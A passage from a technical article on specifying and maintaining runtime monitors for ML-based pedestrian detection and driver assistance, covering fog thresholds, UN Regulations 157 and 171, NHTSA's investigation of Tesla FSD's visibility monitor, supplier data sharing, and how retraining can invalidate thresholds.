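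Teams can also define the FTTI differently. Some engineers end it at the last moment when braking still helps, which here is 1.5 seconds before impact. The FTTI is then 2.5 seconds, and the reaction time no longer includes the braking. Both conventions work, but if a supplier uses one and a carmaker uses the other, their FTTIs will differ by 1.5 seconds.

The start of the interval depends on the kind of fault. Mud usually covers the lens some time before a pedestrian appears, so a monitor that takes several seconds to detect it on an empty street is fast enough in most cases. It is too slow when a lorry sprays the lens just as somebody comes into range. If a detection disappears during an encounter, the monitor must always flag the loss within the short time limit.

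### An alarm inside the fog

An alarm about fog can come too late, even though fog lasts for minutes. For example, suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), steering and controlling its speed under the driver's supervision, when visibility drops to 60 m. If there is a queue of stationary traffic ahead, the driver will first see the last car in it just under two seconds before reaching it.

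At 6 m/s² the car needs 78 m to stop, so it would hit the queue 60 m ahead even if the brakes worked instantly. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes take another 0.35 seconds, the car travels 57 m before it starts to slow and hits the queue at over 100 km/h. To stop within 60 m with the same delays, the car could be going no faster than about 65 km/h.

The alarm must come early enough for the car to slow to 65 km/h before visibility falls to 60 m, which is dangerous at that speed. Slowing gently from 110 to 65 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 152 m. The response time of the driver and brakes adds 57 m, and a monitor that needs half a second to raise the alarm adds another 15 m, for a total of 224 m. If visibility falls evenly from 300 m to 60 m over half a kilometre of road, it is still 167 m when the car is 224 m from the point where it reaches 60 m. The monitor's threshold should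 therefore be 167 m rather than 60 m.

If the car starts slowing without waiting for the driver, the total is 178 m and the threshold can drop from 167 m to 145 m. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms, because visibility is below 145 m less often than it is below 167 m.

No such threshold works for a bank of fog that thickens within 100 m. A car that measures visibility only at its own position will still be in clear air 178 m before the dense part. It would have to recognise the bank from a distance, receive a warning from other vehicles, or drive more slowly whenever fog is likely.

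### Choosing a reaction

An alarm can trigger several reactions, alone or one after another.

| Reaction | Driver assistance | Automated driving | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The driver watches more closely or brakes | Not enough alone, because nobody may be watching | Takes a second or more to have any effect |
| Slow down | The driver gains time and the stopping distance shrinks | The car can continue at a speed that suits what it can see | Traffic behind may be faster |
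| Restrict the function | The car stops offering lane changes, for example | The same, often with a lower top speed | The driver may not know what still works |
| Hand over | The driver is already supervising | The driver may first have to look up and understand the scene | Dangerous just before a hazard |
| Stop | Mainly for a driver who no longer responds | The fallback if nobody takes over | A stationary car in fog is itself a hazard |

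Switching off the example car's emergency braking may be the worst choice. Suppose fog raises the share of missed pedestrians from 5% to 40%. Disabling the function would raise it to 100%, so that makes sense only if fog also makes the car brake for people who aren't there. The driver is already doing all the driving, so the function can stay on as long as a warning keeps the driver from relying on it. A function that continuously steers and controls speed is different, because its smooth driving suggests to the driver that it can see the road. The same fog monitor could therefore reasonably trigger a handover of steering to the driver while leaving emergency braking on.

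A cautious monitor may also switch the function on and off repeatedly. If visibility is close to a threshold of 145 m, small measurement errors move the measured value across it many times a minute. The usual remedy is to use two thresholds. The function might stop at 145 m and resume only once visibility has stayed above 200 m for a minute.

Waiting before the function resumes reduces its availability. With 20 patches of fog an hour, each lasting 15 seconds, the function is off for 5 minutes in every hour if it resumes immediately, and for 25 minutes if it waits one minute after each patch. The driver has to take over 20 times either way. In such conditions it seems better for the car to slow down and keep to the lower speed until the fog has clearly ended.

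### What UN Regulations 157 and 171 require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers systems like the one in the fog case, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The system must be capable of detecting a sensor failure such as misalignment or blockage by mud, but it need only "aim to detect" fog that exceeds the design limits, which the regulation classes as a "system boundary". According to the regulation's introduction, this wording marks requirements that a system may not always be able to fulfil.

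Under Regulation 171, once the system has identified that it is beyond a boundary, it must go into stand-by, notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. The carmaker must prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active modes. When the car is approaching a boundary, the system must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", but the regulation gives no figure. In the fog case, the lead time would be about 8 seconds if the driver slows the car.

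The carmaker has to document any boundaries the system can't detect and satisfy the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. For fog, it could argue that the supervising driver can see the fog. This argument is weaker for low sun or dust, which may impair a camera before they impair a driver's vision. It also weakens as the system improves because, according to the regulation, drivers supervise a better system less closely.

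The text of UN R171 is still changing, so a carmaker should name the version of the regulation in the monitor's specification. The United Nations (2025) notified member countries of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a draft supplement from March 2026 that would modify the requirements on system boundaries. It also lists a related proposal for the original version, which was on a UN working party's agenda for May 2026.

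Regulation 157 is stricter because the car itself does the driving. According to the United Nations treaty record, it has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

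The system must continuously check itself for failures and check the range of its sensors. One example in the regulation is to confirm that, since the car started, the system has detected at least one object at the full range the carmaker declared. This is an attractive monitor condition because it tests how far the car can detect objects and needs no definition of fog. But a detection at the start of a journey can't be used to rule out fog half an hour later, so the monitor has to keep repeating the check. On an empty road, the monitor can't distinguish poor visibility from a lack of objects.

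Regulation 157 also requires the car to adapt its speed to bad weather and to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. With 60 m of visibility, 0.6 seconds before the brakes take effect and braking at 6 m/s², it can stop in time from at most about 85 km/h. If the car can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over, and it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't. The system may not simply deactivate when there is a risk of collision in conditions harder than those the regulation specifies.

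Neither regulation sets requirements for the example car's emergency braking itself, but Regulation 171 requires cars with continuous assistance to have such braking and forbids the assistance from suppressing it. Carmakers planning automated driving beyond lane keeping should also check the status of the UN's general regulation on automated driving systems, which isn't limited to one function.

### Computing time and memory

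A monitor can meet its time limit only if the car's computer has enough spare processing time. If the example car's network takes 22 ms of the 33 ms available for each frame, and the tracker and braking decision take another 5 ms, the monitor has 6 ms left. Simple image checks and rules about vanishing pedestrians fit into this time. In its road test, SENTIL took less than 12 ms per cycle on a computer that was not also running a perception network.

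A foundation model that takes 40 ms can't check every frame. It could run three times a second on a spare part of the processor, but its latest result would then be up to 0.37 seconds old. That is fast enough to recognise an unlit street, but noticing that a pedestrian has disappeared from the detections requires a faster check. The Qualcomm team's requirements for hands-off driving allow a similar delay of 300 ms, or 9 m at 110 km/h, in responding to a change in conditions.

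The choice of method matters even more for memory. If the monitor summarises each of 100,000 training images as a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, storing all the vectors takes about 307 MB.

| Method | Memory | Multiplications per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Angle to the average vector | 3 kB | about 800 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.4 MB | about 590,000 |
| Nearest neighbour, searching all vectors | 307 MB | about 77 million |

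The network that produces the vectors needs another 344 MB of memory at the same precision if it has 86 million parameters. Running an ensemble of five detectors one after another would take the example car 110 ms per frame, more than three times the time available.

The monitor shares its hardware with other software. In November 2026 Tesla began to release version 15 of its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which now shows the driver a generated video of the surroundings. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Elon Musk said that this video takes up half of one of the accelerators in the car's computer, and Tesla says the previous display needed more. A carmaker whose monitor needs similar capacity has to reserve it before other features use it.

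### Keeping the network from disturbing the monitor

If a monitor with an ASIL grade shares a computer with an ungraded network, ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, which means a fault in the ungraded software must not cause the graded software to fail. Interference can occur through memory, timing or communication.

A programming error in the network's software could overwrite the monitor's threshold. Hardware memory protection prevents this by stopping each program from writing outside its own area. Timing is harder to protect. The network itself takes about the same time for every image, but the step that removes overlapping boxes takes longer when there are many people, so the monitor could run late at crowded crossings, where it matters most. The operating system should guarantee the monitor its own time slot, and a separate timer should raise an alarm if the monitor misses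 it. The team should size that slot using the longest computing time in a crowded scene, including delays when both programs wait for the same memory, because measurements on an average street are not enough.

Communication can fail without any visible error. If the camera software repeats an old frame, a check for brightness or familiar scenes will accept it, because nothing in the picture is wrong. A counter and a checksum on each frame let the monitor recognise repeated or damaged data.

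The warning needs protection too. If ungraded software draws it on the screen, a crash in that software can keep the driver from seeing it even when the monitor works. Drivers also can't treat the video in FSD version 15 as an independent check. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, Tesla says that the same network drives the car and generates the video. If the network overlooks a vehicle in fog, the video may well omit it too.

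### The US investigation of Tesla's monitor

The United States applies neither UN regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects afterwards. Its longest examination of a visibility monitor concerns Tesla's FSD, which relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

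NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. In one crash, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3s. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage, and expanded it from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles.

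By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, states that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's opening summary for the engineering analysis, which has the same title, adds six recent incidents for review.

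The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes or affected the other six.

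The nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. When a monitor warns in time and the driver slows down, there is no crash report, so nobody outside Tesla can count its successes. The number of failures is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

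### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 requests. It is a useful checklist for anyone specifying a monitor, because it covers decisions that should be documented before a car is sold. The letter excludes conditions the car can deal with by itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers and darkness with headlights. The next table applies the letter's central questions to the motorway car, assuming that the car slows by itself and that fog thickens over half a kilometre.

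| What NHTSA asks | Possible answer for the motorway car |
|---|---|
| Which conditions does the system recognise but tolerate? | Fog with visibility above 145 m |
| Which make it disengage, and at what severity? | Fog below 145 m, after the car has slowed |
| Which can it not recognise? | A bank of fog that thickens within 100 m |
| How long from the first sight of the obscurity to its recognition? | About 10.8 s, of which 0.3 s is computing |
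| How long from recognition to the decision? | 0.1 s |
| How long from recognition to the alert? | 0.2 s |
| How long from the alert to disengagement? | 6.6 s |
| What does the car do in the meantime? | It slows to 65 km/h at 2 m/s² |

The row on conditions the system can't recognise is the hardest to fill in honestly, because a team has to know about a condition before it can list it. NHTSA also asks how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would show whether the other answers are plausible.

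Several of NHTSA's requests ask what triggers each alert and at what confidence value, what colour, size, loudness, position and duration it has, and whether the driver can dismiss it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. There may be a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore a loud alarm that is often wrong. But drivers take longer to react to a less noticeable alert, so the monitor's threshold has to account for the alert's design. If the driver in the fog case needs 3 seconds to react instead of 1.5, the car travels another 46 m, and the monitor would have to raise its alarm at a visibility of 189 m instead of 167 m.

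NHTSA requests the same information about two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker: the size of the datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the threshold, and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections. It also requests ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. A carmaker that had kept the records described in the sections on data and thresholds could use them to answer most of these requests.

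In another request, NHTSA asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility after April 2023, and whether this increased missed detections. NHTSA seems to take missed detections more seriously than false braking in Tesla's case. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that, on the day NHTSA sent the letter, it closed that inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low. The inquiry wasn't specifically about monitors, so its closure doesn't mean that braking too often is acceptable in general.

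Tesla has also said that better cameras will remove part of the problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA asks for test results and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash. It also asks for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

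The letter also contains questions about whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk are accurate, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". They matter technically because the time budget is based on the assumption that the driver is ready to act. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, but no reply or recall has become public, and NHTSA has not established a defect. Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Its release notes for version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better speed handling in bad weather. They also list "decreasing strictness" of driver monitoring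 in the faster driving profiles, which fits poorly with relying on the driver in fog.

Tesla also points to its safety record of one major collision per 6 million miles on FSD, compared with one per 2 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. No outsider has audited these figures, and they don't separate fog or glare from clear weather. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the last 5 seconds before impact, as *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes, whereas NHTSA uses a 15-second window. If a monitor hands over control 8 seconds before a crash, NHTSA's investigation covers the crash but Tesla's FSD statistics omit it.

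## Writing the requirement down and keeping it in step with the data

NHTSA had to ask Tesla for conditions, thresholds and times one by one. A carmaker can record these facts before the sale by writing one requirement for each detection target. Suppose the specification for the example car contains only the sentence "The monitor shall detect bad weather."

One team reads the wiper speed and switches emergency braking off when the wipers run at their fastest setting. Another team trains a small network to recognise rain, snow and fog in the camera image, and shows the driver a warning. Both monitors satisfy the requirement as written. In heavy rain by day, which the training data may cover well, the first monitor switches emergency braking off and the second leaves it on. In light rain at night, for which the data contain no pedestrians, the first monitor leaves emergency braking on. The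 second may give no warning either, because its training images come from the same collection and show no rain at night.

### The requirement, field by field

The next table rewrites the sentence for one target, rain at night. All its values are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry for the example car |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian on a wet street at night because the network misses the person |
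| Detection target | Out-of-distribution input: rain or a wet road at night |
| Data requirement and dataset version | "The images include pedestrians in rain at night." Dataset 4.2, used to train network 2.1, contains none |
| Condition | The sun is more than 6° below the horizon, and the rain sensor reports at least 0.5 mm an hour or has done so in the last 30 minutes |
| Allowed missed detections | No timely alarm in at most 5% of wet-night drives |
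| Allowed false alarms | At most one in ten hours of other driving |
| Time limit | 3 seconds from the start of the condition to the warning |
| Reaction | Warn the driver that pedestrian detection is limited, and keep emergency braking on |
| Test evidence | 59 independent wet-night drives without a miss, and 30 hours of other driving without a false alarm |
| Owner | The carmaker's function owner for emergency braking |

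The hazard determines the reaction. Wet asphalt might also make the network classify reflections as people, but the hazard is then ghost braking. That hazard needs its own requirement, with a different reaction to the same weather.

"Night" begins here when the sun is 6° below the horizon, which the car can calculate from its clock and position. The 30 minutes are included because a street stays wet after the rain has stopped and the rain sensor reads zero. The car can still misjudge its situation, and *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of ML components, warns that it may be uncertain whether a context such as rain or night applies. The test therefore needs an independent record of whether the road was wet, because using the rain sensor as the reference would mean comparing the sensor with itself.

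*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends setting measurable targets for the error limits, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The example counts drives instead of frames, and its figure of 59 drives without a miss comes from the same calculation as the 300 test pedestrians for the coverage table. If the monitor misses in one drive, the team needs 93 drives in total to support the same limit.

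Few teams know such numbers at the start. Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks*, advise leaving target values open until late in the design, because early numbers give a false sense of accuracy. A field can safely be left open if it records who will fill it in and by what date.

The time limit is loose because a street is usually wet long before a pedestrian appears. In the worst case, a car leaves a tunnel at 50 km/h into rain and travels 42 m before the warning. The safety engineer has to decide whether that distance is acceptable.

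Companies may want to leave the owner field blank more than any other. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. This was a reasonable compromise for a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, but for a production car, somebody has to decide whether the requirement still holds when the dataset changes.

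In one sentence, the requirement now reads: "On a wet road at night, as defined in the condition, the monitor shall warn the driver within 3 seconds that pedestrian detection is limited, and emergency braking shall stay on." Drivers in a rainy city would see this warning so often that they might ignore it. The better remedy is to collect the missing images, which the data field identifies.

### What each party has to tell the others

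No single party can fill in all the fields.

| Who knows it | What they must tell the others | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | The promised ODD, the countries of sale, the camera position, the spare computing time and the design of the alert | The supplier trains for the wrong streets, or the monitor doesn't fit on the computer |
| Safety engineer | The hazard, how much of the risk the monitor must cover, and where the FTTI starts and ends | The alarm triggers the wrong reaction or comes too late |
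| Supplier | How software changes the image before the network receives it, known weaknesses, earlier training data and every new version | The monitor measures a different image from the one the network receives, or covers last year's weaknesses |
| Data team | What it collected, which combinations are missing, how annotators defined each label and what it has relabelled | The monitor's condition doesn't match the data |

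If the annotators labelled a street as "rain" only when drops were falling, some of the 19,500 pedestrians counted under dry, lit nights in the coverage table may have been walking on wet asphalt. The network could then be better on wet streets than the table indicates, and the 30-minute rule might cause unnecessary alarms. Only the data team can explain how the annotators used the label, and they will do so only if the monitor's author asks.

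Companies also have to agree on when to exchange such facts. *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) concerns cybersecurity, where carmakers also build their case partly from suppliers' evidence. It concludes that customers and suppliers need to align their processes, and that evidence is difficult to share because it is sensitive. If the supplier of the pedestrian detector delivers a new network every six weeks and the carmaker reviews evidence twice a year, most versions will reach cars with evidence about an older version.

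### What a supplier could share

A supplier has commercial reasons for secrecy. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) reports that practitioners at autonomous driving companies feared that sharing safety-critical data would reveal how their company defines safety and builds its ML infrastructure, where its vehicles are most likely to fail, and where liability could change hands. They were talking about publication. A supplier that informs one customer under a confidentiality agreement takes a smaller risk, but the carmaker may also be negotiating with the supplier's competitors.

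It helps to negotiate over individual facts instead of "access to the model".

| Fact | What it gives away | What the monitor gains | What the carmaker can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data coverage: number of pedestrians for each combination of light, weather, size and distance | Where the supplier has invested in data, but no images | A list of combinations that need an alarm | Treat every combination as uncovered until its own tests pass |
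| Failure cases: conditions with their miss rates | Weak points that a competitor could advertise | Conditions based on this network's real errors | Search for weaknesses with its own labelled recordings |
| Calibration results: share of correct detections by score and condition | Little beyond overall performance | A meaning for each score threshold | Build the same table from its own recordings |
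| Change notes for each version | Some of the supplier's development priorities | A list of tests to repeat | Repeat all tests after every delivery |

None of these facts includes the network's weights, structure or training images. Data coverage seems the best place to start, because the carmaker can't reconstruct it from outside. The carmaker can measure failures and calibration itself, though it would have to record and label thousands of pedestrians. To keep those tests independent, it would still need to know where and when the supplier recorded the training images.

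If the supplier refuses every request, the carmaker can still write a usable requirement for rain at night, since the sun's position and the rain sensor do not depend on the network. But it loses the justification for the data field. It would have to assume that the training data contain no wet nights, and might warn drivers for years about a weakness the supplier had already fixed.

### Linking the architecture views

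The fields of a requirement refer to documents that different teams maintain. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study based on ten interviews, proposes connecting these documents through the system's architecture.

An architecture view describes a system from the standpoint of one concern, such as data or safety. The proposal takes its views from a 2022 framework by Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione, which arranges 52 views in a grid. Each column is a concern, and the four rows cover, in order, a rough analysis of the problem, a concept, a detailed design and behaviour at runtime. Explicit links, called correspondences, connect views in the same row. Each link must have a counterpart in the row below. If the counterpart is missing, the team either creates it or decides that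 the original link was unnecessary.

For the example car, the concept might link "the ODD includes wet nights" to "the data include wet nights". In the detailed design, the team has to link a definition of wet nights to actual images. Dataset 4.2 contains no such images, so the team would find the gap at this step.

The 2022 paper demonstrates the grid on an automatic emergency braking system. The camera's mounting position affects the minimum height of a person the system must detect, for example 1 m, and this height determines which images the data team selects. In a second case, engineers put two detection algorithms on separate processors so that one fault can't disable both. When somebody wants to replace the two processors with a single, more powerful one years later, the link from the hardware view to the safety view shows why there were two.

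Heyn and colleagues interviewed four developers, one from each project that used the framework. One said it connected the operating context, hardware, model and training data much better than his company's earlier processes. Two found it easier to trace design decisions. One had trouble deciding where to start, and all four wanted software to support the method. The interviewers had designed the framework themselves, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

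In 2024, Heyn and colleagues compared the 17 themes from their interviews with the problems that the framework was meant to solve. They proposed a link between the corresponding views where two themes were related.

| Linked views | Application to the example car |
|---|---|
| ODD and data | Every combination of light and weather in the ODD has a row in the coverage table |
| Data and model | A new dataset version calls for a new calibration table |
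| Data and runtime monitor | An empty cell in the coverage table leads to a monitor condition |
| Safety and data | The hazard analysis determines which cells the team must fill |
| Safety and model | The safety argument includes the network's miss rate as well as the monitor's catch rate |

Nobody tested this proposal in a project, and the researchers say that building and trying out a prototype was outside the scope of their study. They also found that two of their six groups of themes, the cost of monitoring and unsuitable safety standards, matched no part of the framework. They consider a defined process more useful than an architecture view for addressing undocumented habits in data selection.

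A stated link shows that two documents depend on each other, but when one of them changes, someone has to follow the link and repeat the test to check whether the threshold is still right. For a single monitor, a small team could probably get much of the benefit from the data field in the requirement, without maintaining 52 views.

### Five recommendations and six experts

The article ends with five recommendations. On 24 November 2023 the researchers attended a meeting of another project, on requirements for automotive perception systems, and asked everyone there to rate the recommendations. Six people answered: three from industry, one from academia and two who work in both.

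| Recommendation | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relate confidence scores to measured performance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace undocumented habits of data selection | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Divide safety requirements between model and monitor, so that the monitor needs less computing power | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
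| Relate data and monitor requirements to architecture decisions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The experts also rated seven statements about what requirements engineering should contribute. One expert disagreed that it can play a crucial role in balancing suppliers' secrecy against the needs of a safety argument. One disagreed that it should provide models that trace monitors to high-level requirements such as safety. Two were neutral on the need for methods to find runtime checks that don't reduce the system's performance.

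The researchers collected ratings but no reasons, so the dissent is hard to interpret. The disagreement about secrecy could come from someone who has seen a supplier lose business, or from someone who thinks lawyers should settle the matter. The respondents were the people at one meeting of a closely related project, although the researchers describe the selection as random. Ratings from six such people can show that practitioners don't find the recommendations absurd, but not that the recommendations work.

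The recommendation on confidence scores is the easiest to follow because it doesn't depend on the supplier's consent. The recommendation on dividing safety requirements is based on the expectation that a monitor with less responsibility can be smaller and faster. This is plausible, but the article contains no measurements of it, which may be why half of the experts stayed neutral.

### Trace links in practice

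Safety standards already require traceability, the ability to follow a requirement to its tests and back. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), all current standards emphasise links between the specification, the test results and the safety indicators collected on the road, but nobody has yet established a comprehensive approach for AI. Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees also described difficulties with traceability.

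Borg and colleagues published a matrix for SMIRK that links 12 requirements on the ML component to its data requirements. The monitor's requirement, to reject input that does not resemble the training data, is linked to four data requirements, which cover the types of non-pedestrian objects, the range of environmental conditions, and the balance of gender and of age. It is not linked to the requirement that the images show all types of pedestrian. The monitor failed on this point when it rejected the construction worker. A link would have given a reviewer reason to ask whether the monitor had learned from every type of pedestrian.

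The matrix has two more weaknesses. It has columns for only 19 of the 20 data requirements. The missing one requires both positive and negative examples, which are very important for a monitor that must tell them apart. The matrix also marks the limit on repeated misses within five frames as unrelated to the data, although SMIRK probably exceeded that limit because the monitor rejected the construction worker.

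### What a change makes invalid

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without an obvious failure. It lists retraining, a replaced or recalibrated sensor and a wider operating domain among the possible causes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests checking which parameters, time limits and test cases each change invalidates.

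| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Score thresholds, the network's weak spots, the monitor's catch rate, limits on inner values, computing time | Calibration, tests of each coverage cell, threshold fitting, timing in crowded scenes |
| New or moved camera | Limits on brightness and sharpness, distance estimates, the smallest visible person, the match between training images and the car | Image checks and threshold fitting on recordings from the new camera, then the tests of network and monitor |
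| New country | The ODD, data coverage, false alarm rates, the frequency of each condition | Coverage table for the new country, local test drives, a review of each condition's wording |

A monitor that uses the network's internal values has to learn them again after each retraining. The computation may take little time, but the time varies by dataset. In experiments with small images, *Into the Unknown* (2020) reports 228 seconds to retrain a network for traffic signs and 194 seconds to retrain its monitor. For a set of small photographs, the monitor took 2,477 seconds, almost ten times as long as the network. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a rule-based monitor, with readable rules, that can continue learning from its existing rules when the network is replaced. A separate monitor that reads only the camera image needs a new test but no retraining.

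Moving a car to a new country can affect even a condition that looks universal. North of about 60.5° latitude, the sun doesn't sink 6° below the horizon at midsummer, so the condition for rain at night would never hold then, and the car would treat the darkest hour as dusk. Treating it as dusk is correct only if the network works at dusk in rain, where the example's dataset has 4,000 pedestrians. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the simpler example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicles, weather and road layout differ. Thresholds may also stop working after such a move because, according to *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, the few studies of how to choose them typically assume that the data on the road resemble the training data.

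### A threshold that new data made invalid

Adding data to fill one gap can also break a monitor for an unrelated requirement. Suppose the example car has another requirement that concerns glare from low sun. Its monitor reads one feature of the network and raises an alarm when the value is more than 3 standard deviations from the training average. In dataset 4.2 the feature averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the monitor accepts values from 70 to 130. Frames with glare have values around 150 and trigger the alarm.

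The data team now adds 25,000 images of wet nights to the existing 100,000. In the new images the feature averages 50, again with a standard deviation of 10. The average of the enlarged dataset is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90,

and its variance is

10² + 0.8 × (100 − 90)² + 0.2 × (50 − 90)² = 500,

which gives a standard deviation of 22.4. With the same threshold of 3, the monitor accepts values from 23 to 157. It no longer raises an alarm for glare at 150, although none of the new images shows glare.

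The threshold in the requirement is still 3, so someone who reads only that line will miss the problem. The data field reveals it, because it names dataset 4.2 while the car runs on dataset 5.0. A simple script can compare the two versions and block the release until somebody repeats the glare test. One repair is to store separate averages for the old and new images. Glare then lies 5 standard deviations from one average and 10 from the other, so it triggers the alarm again. This calculation optimistically assumes that retraining leaves the feature unchanged.

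The owner should also review the wet-night requirement. If the retrained network passes its tests on wet nights, the owner should withdraw the requirement so that the car stops warning drivers about a weakness the network no longer has.

### Releasing and watching an update

*Towards Safe World Models* describes releasing a new version in stages. The team first runs it on sets of ordinary and difficult cases that stay the same between versions. Next, the team runs it in cars without giving it full control, and compares its alarms and outcomes with expectations. The team should also be able to return to the old version, which for the example car means restoring the old monitor thresholds as well as the old network. Each alarm record should contain the time, the model version, the sensor configuration, the action, the reason and the result. Without the version numbers, the team can't tell whether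 a rise in alarms came from the weather or from an update.

Frequent checks after release produce their own false alarms. Suppose the data team labels a sample of frames every day and tests at the usual 5% significance level whether the scores are still calibrated. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false warning after two weeks is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Over a year the team can expect about 18 false warnings. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes this problem and proposes PITMonitor, a test designed to stay valid however often a team checks the results. A simpler remedy is to check less often and set a stricter limit in advance.

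According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, targeted tests are sufficient after some minor changes, without a full repetition, but better average performance alone does not justify releasing an update.

### Language models as drafting aids

Keeping so many links up to date is tedious, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. *TVR* (2025) presents a tool that looks up similar examples, then checks whether a link between a customer's requirement and a system requirement is valid. The tool was 98.87% accurate on automotive requirements and 97.13% accurate when the wording followed unfamiliar templates. It was correct 85.50% of the time when finding missing links.

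Accuracy can make such a tool look better than it is. If 20 of a project's 1,000 links are wrong, a program that approves every link is 98% accurate but finds none of the errors. A team should therefore check what share of the wrong links the tool detects. TVR also compares one text with another, whereas a monitor's most important links lead to dataset versions and test results.

Other tools help with the analysis that comes before the requirement. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) uses language models to retrieve relevant documents and derive safety requirements from them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that helps complete a hazard analysis and trace its parts, and reports high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had written.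 *SAFARI* (2026) introduces an industrial benchmark for such tools, which should make them easier to compare.

The main danger in using a language model to write requirements is that a requirement can read well but not work. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) warns that language models may invent signals, violate the architecture's interfaces or ignore causal constraints. For rain at night, a model might specify a road-wetness sensor that the example car doesn't have. The paper proposes tying each generated element to an authoritative source. A language model could be useful for drafting the table for a new detection target or looking for empty fields, as long as an engineer checks every signal, number and version against the original documents.

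### A checklist for the reviewer

Reviewers find more problems if they work separately first. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data specification. Each reviewer read the document from an assigned perspective, and the group compared findings two weeks later. The inspection of the system requirements added two requirements on the size and appearance of pedestrians, which the authors had overlooked.

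The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many problems they missed. If one reviewer finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same problems.

| Question for the reviewer | Return the requirement if |
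|---|---|
| Which accident does the alarm help prevent? | The reaction would not help in that accident |
| Is there exactly one detection target? | The text uses a collective term such as "bad weather" or "unusual input" |
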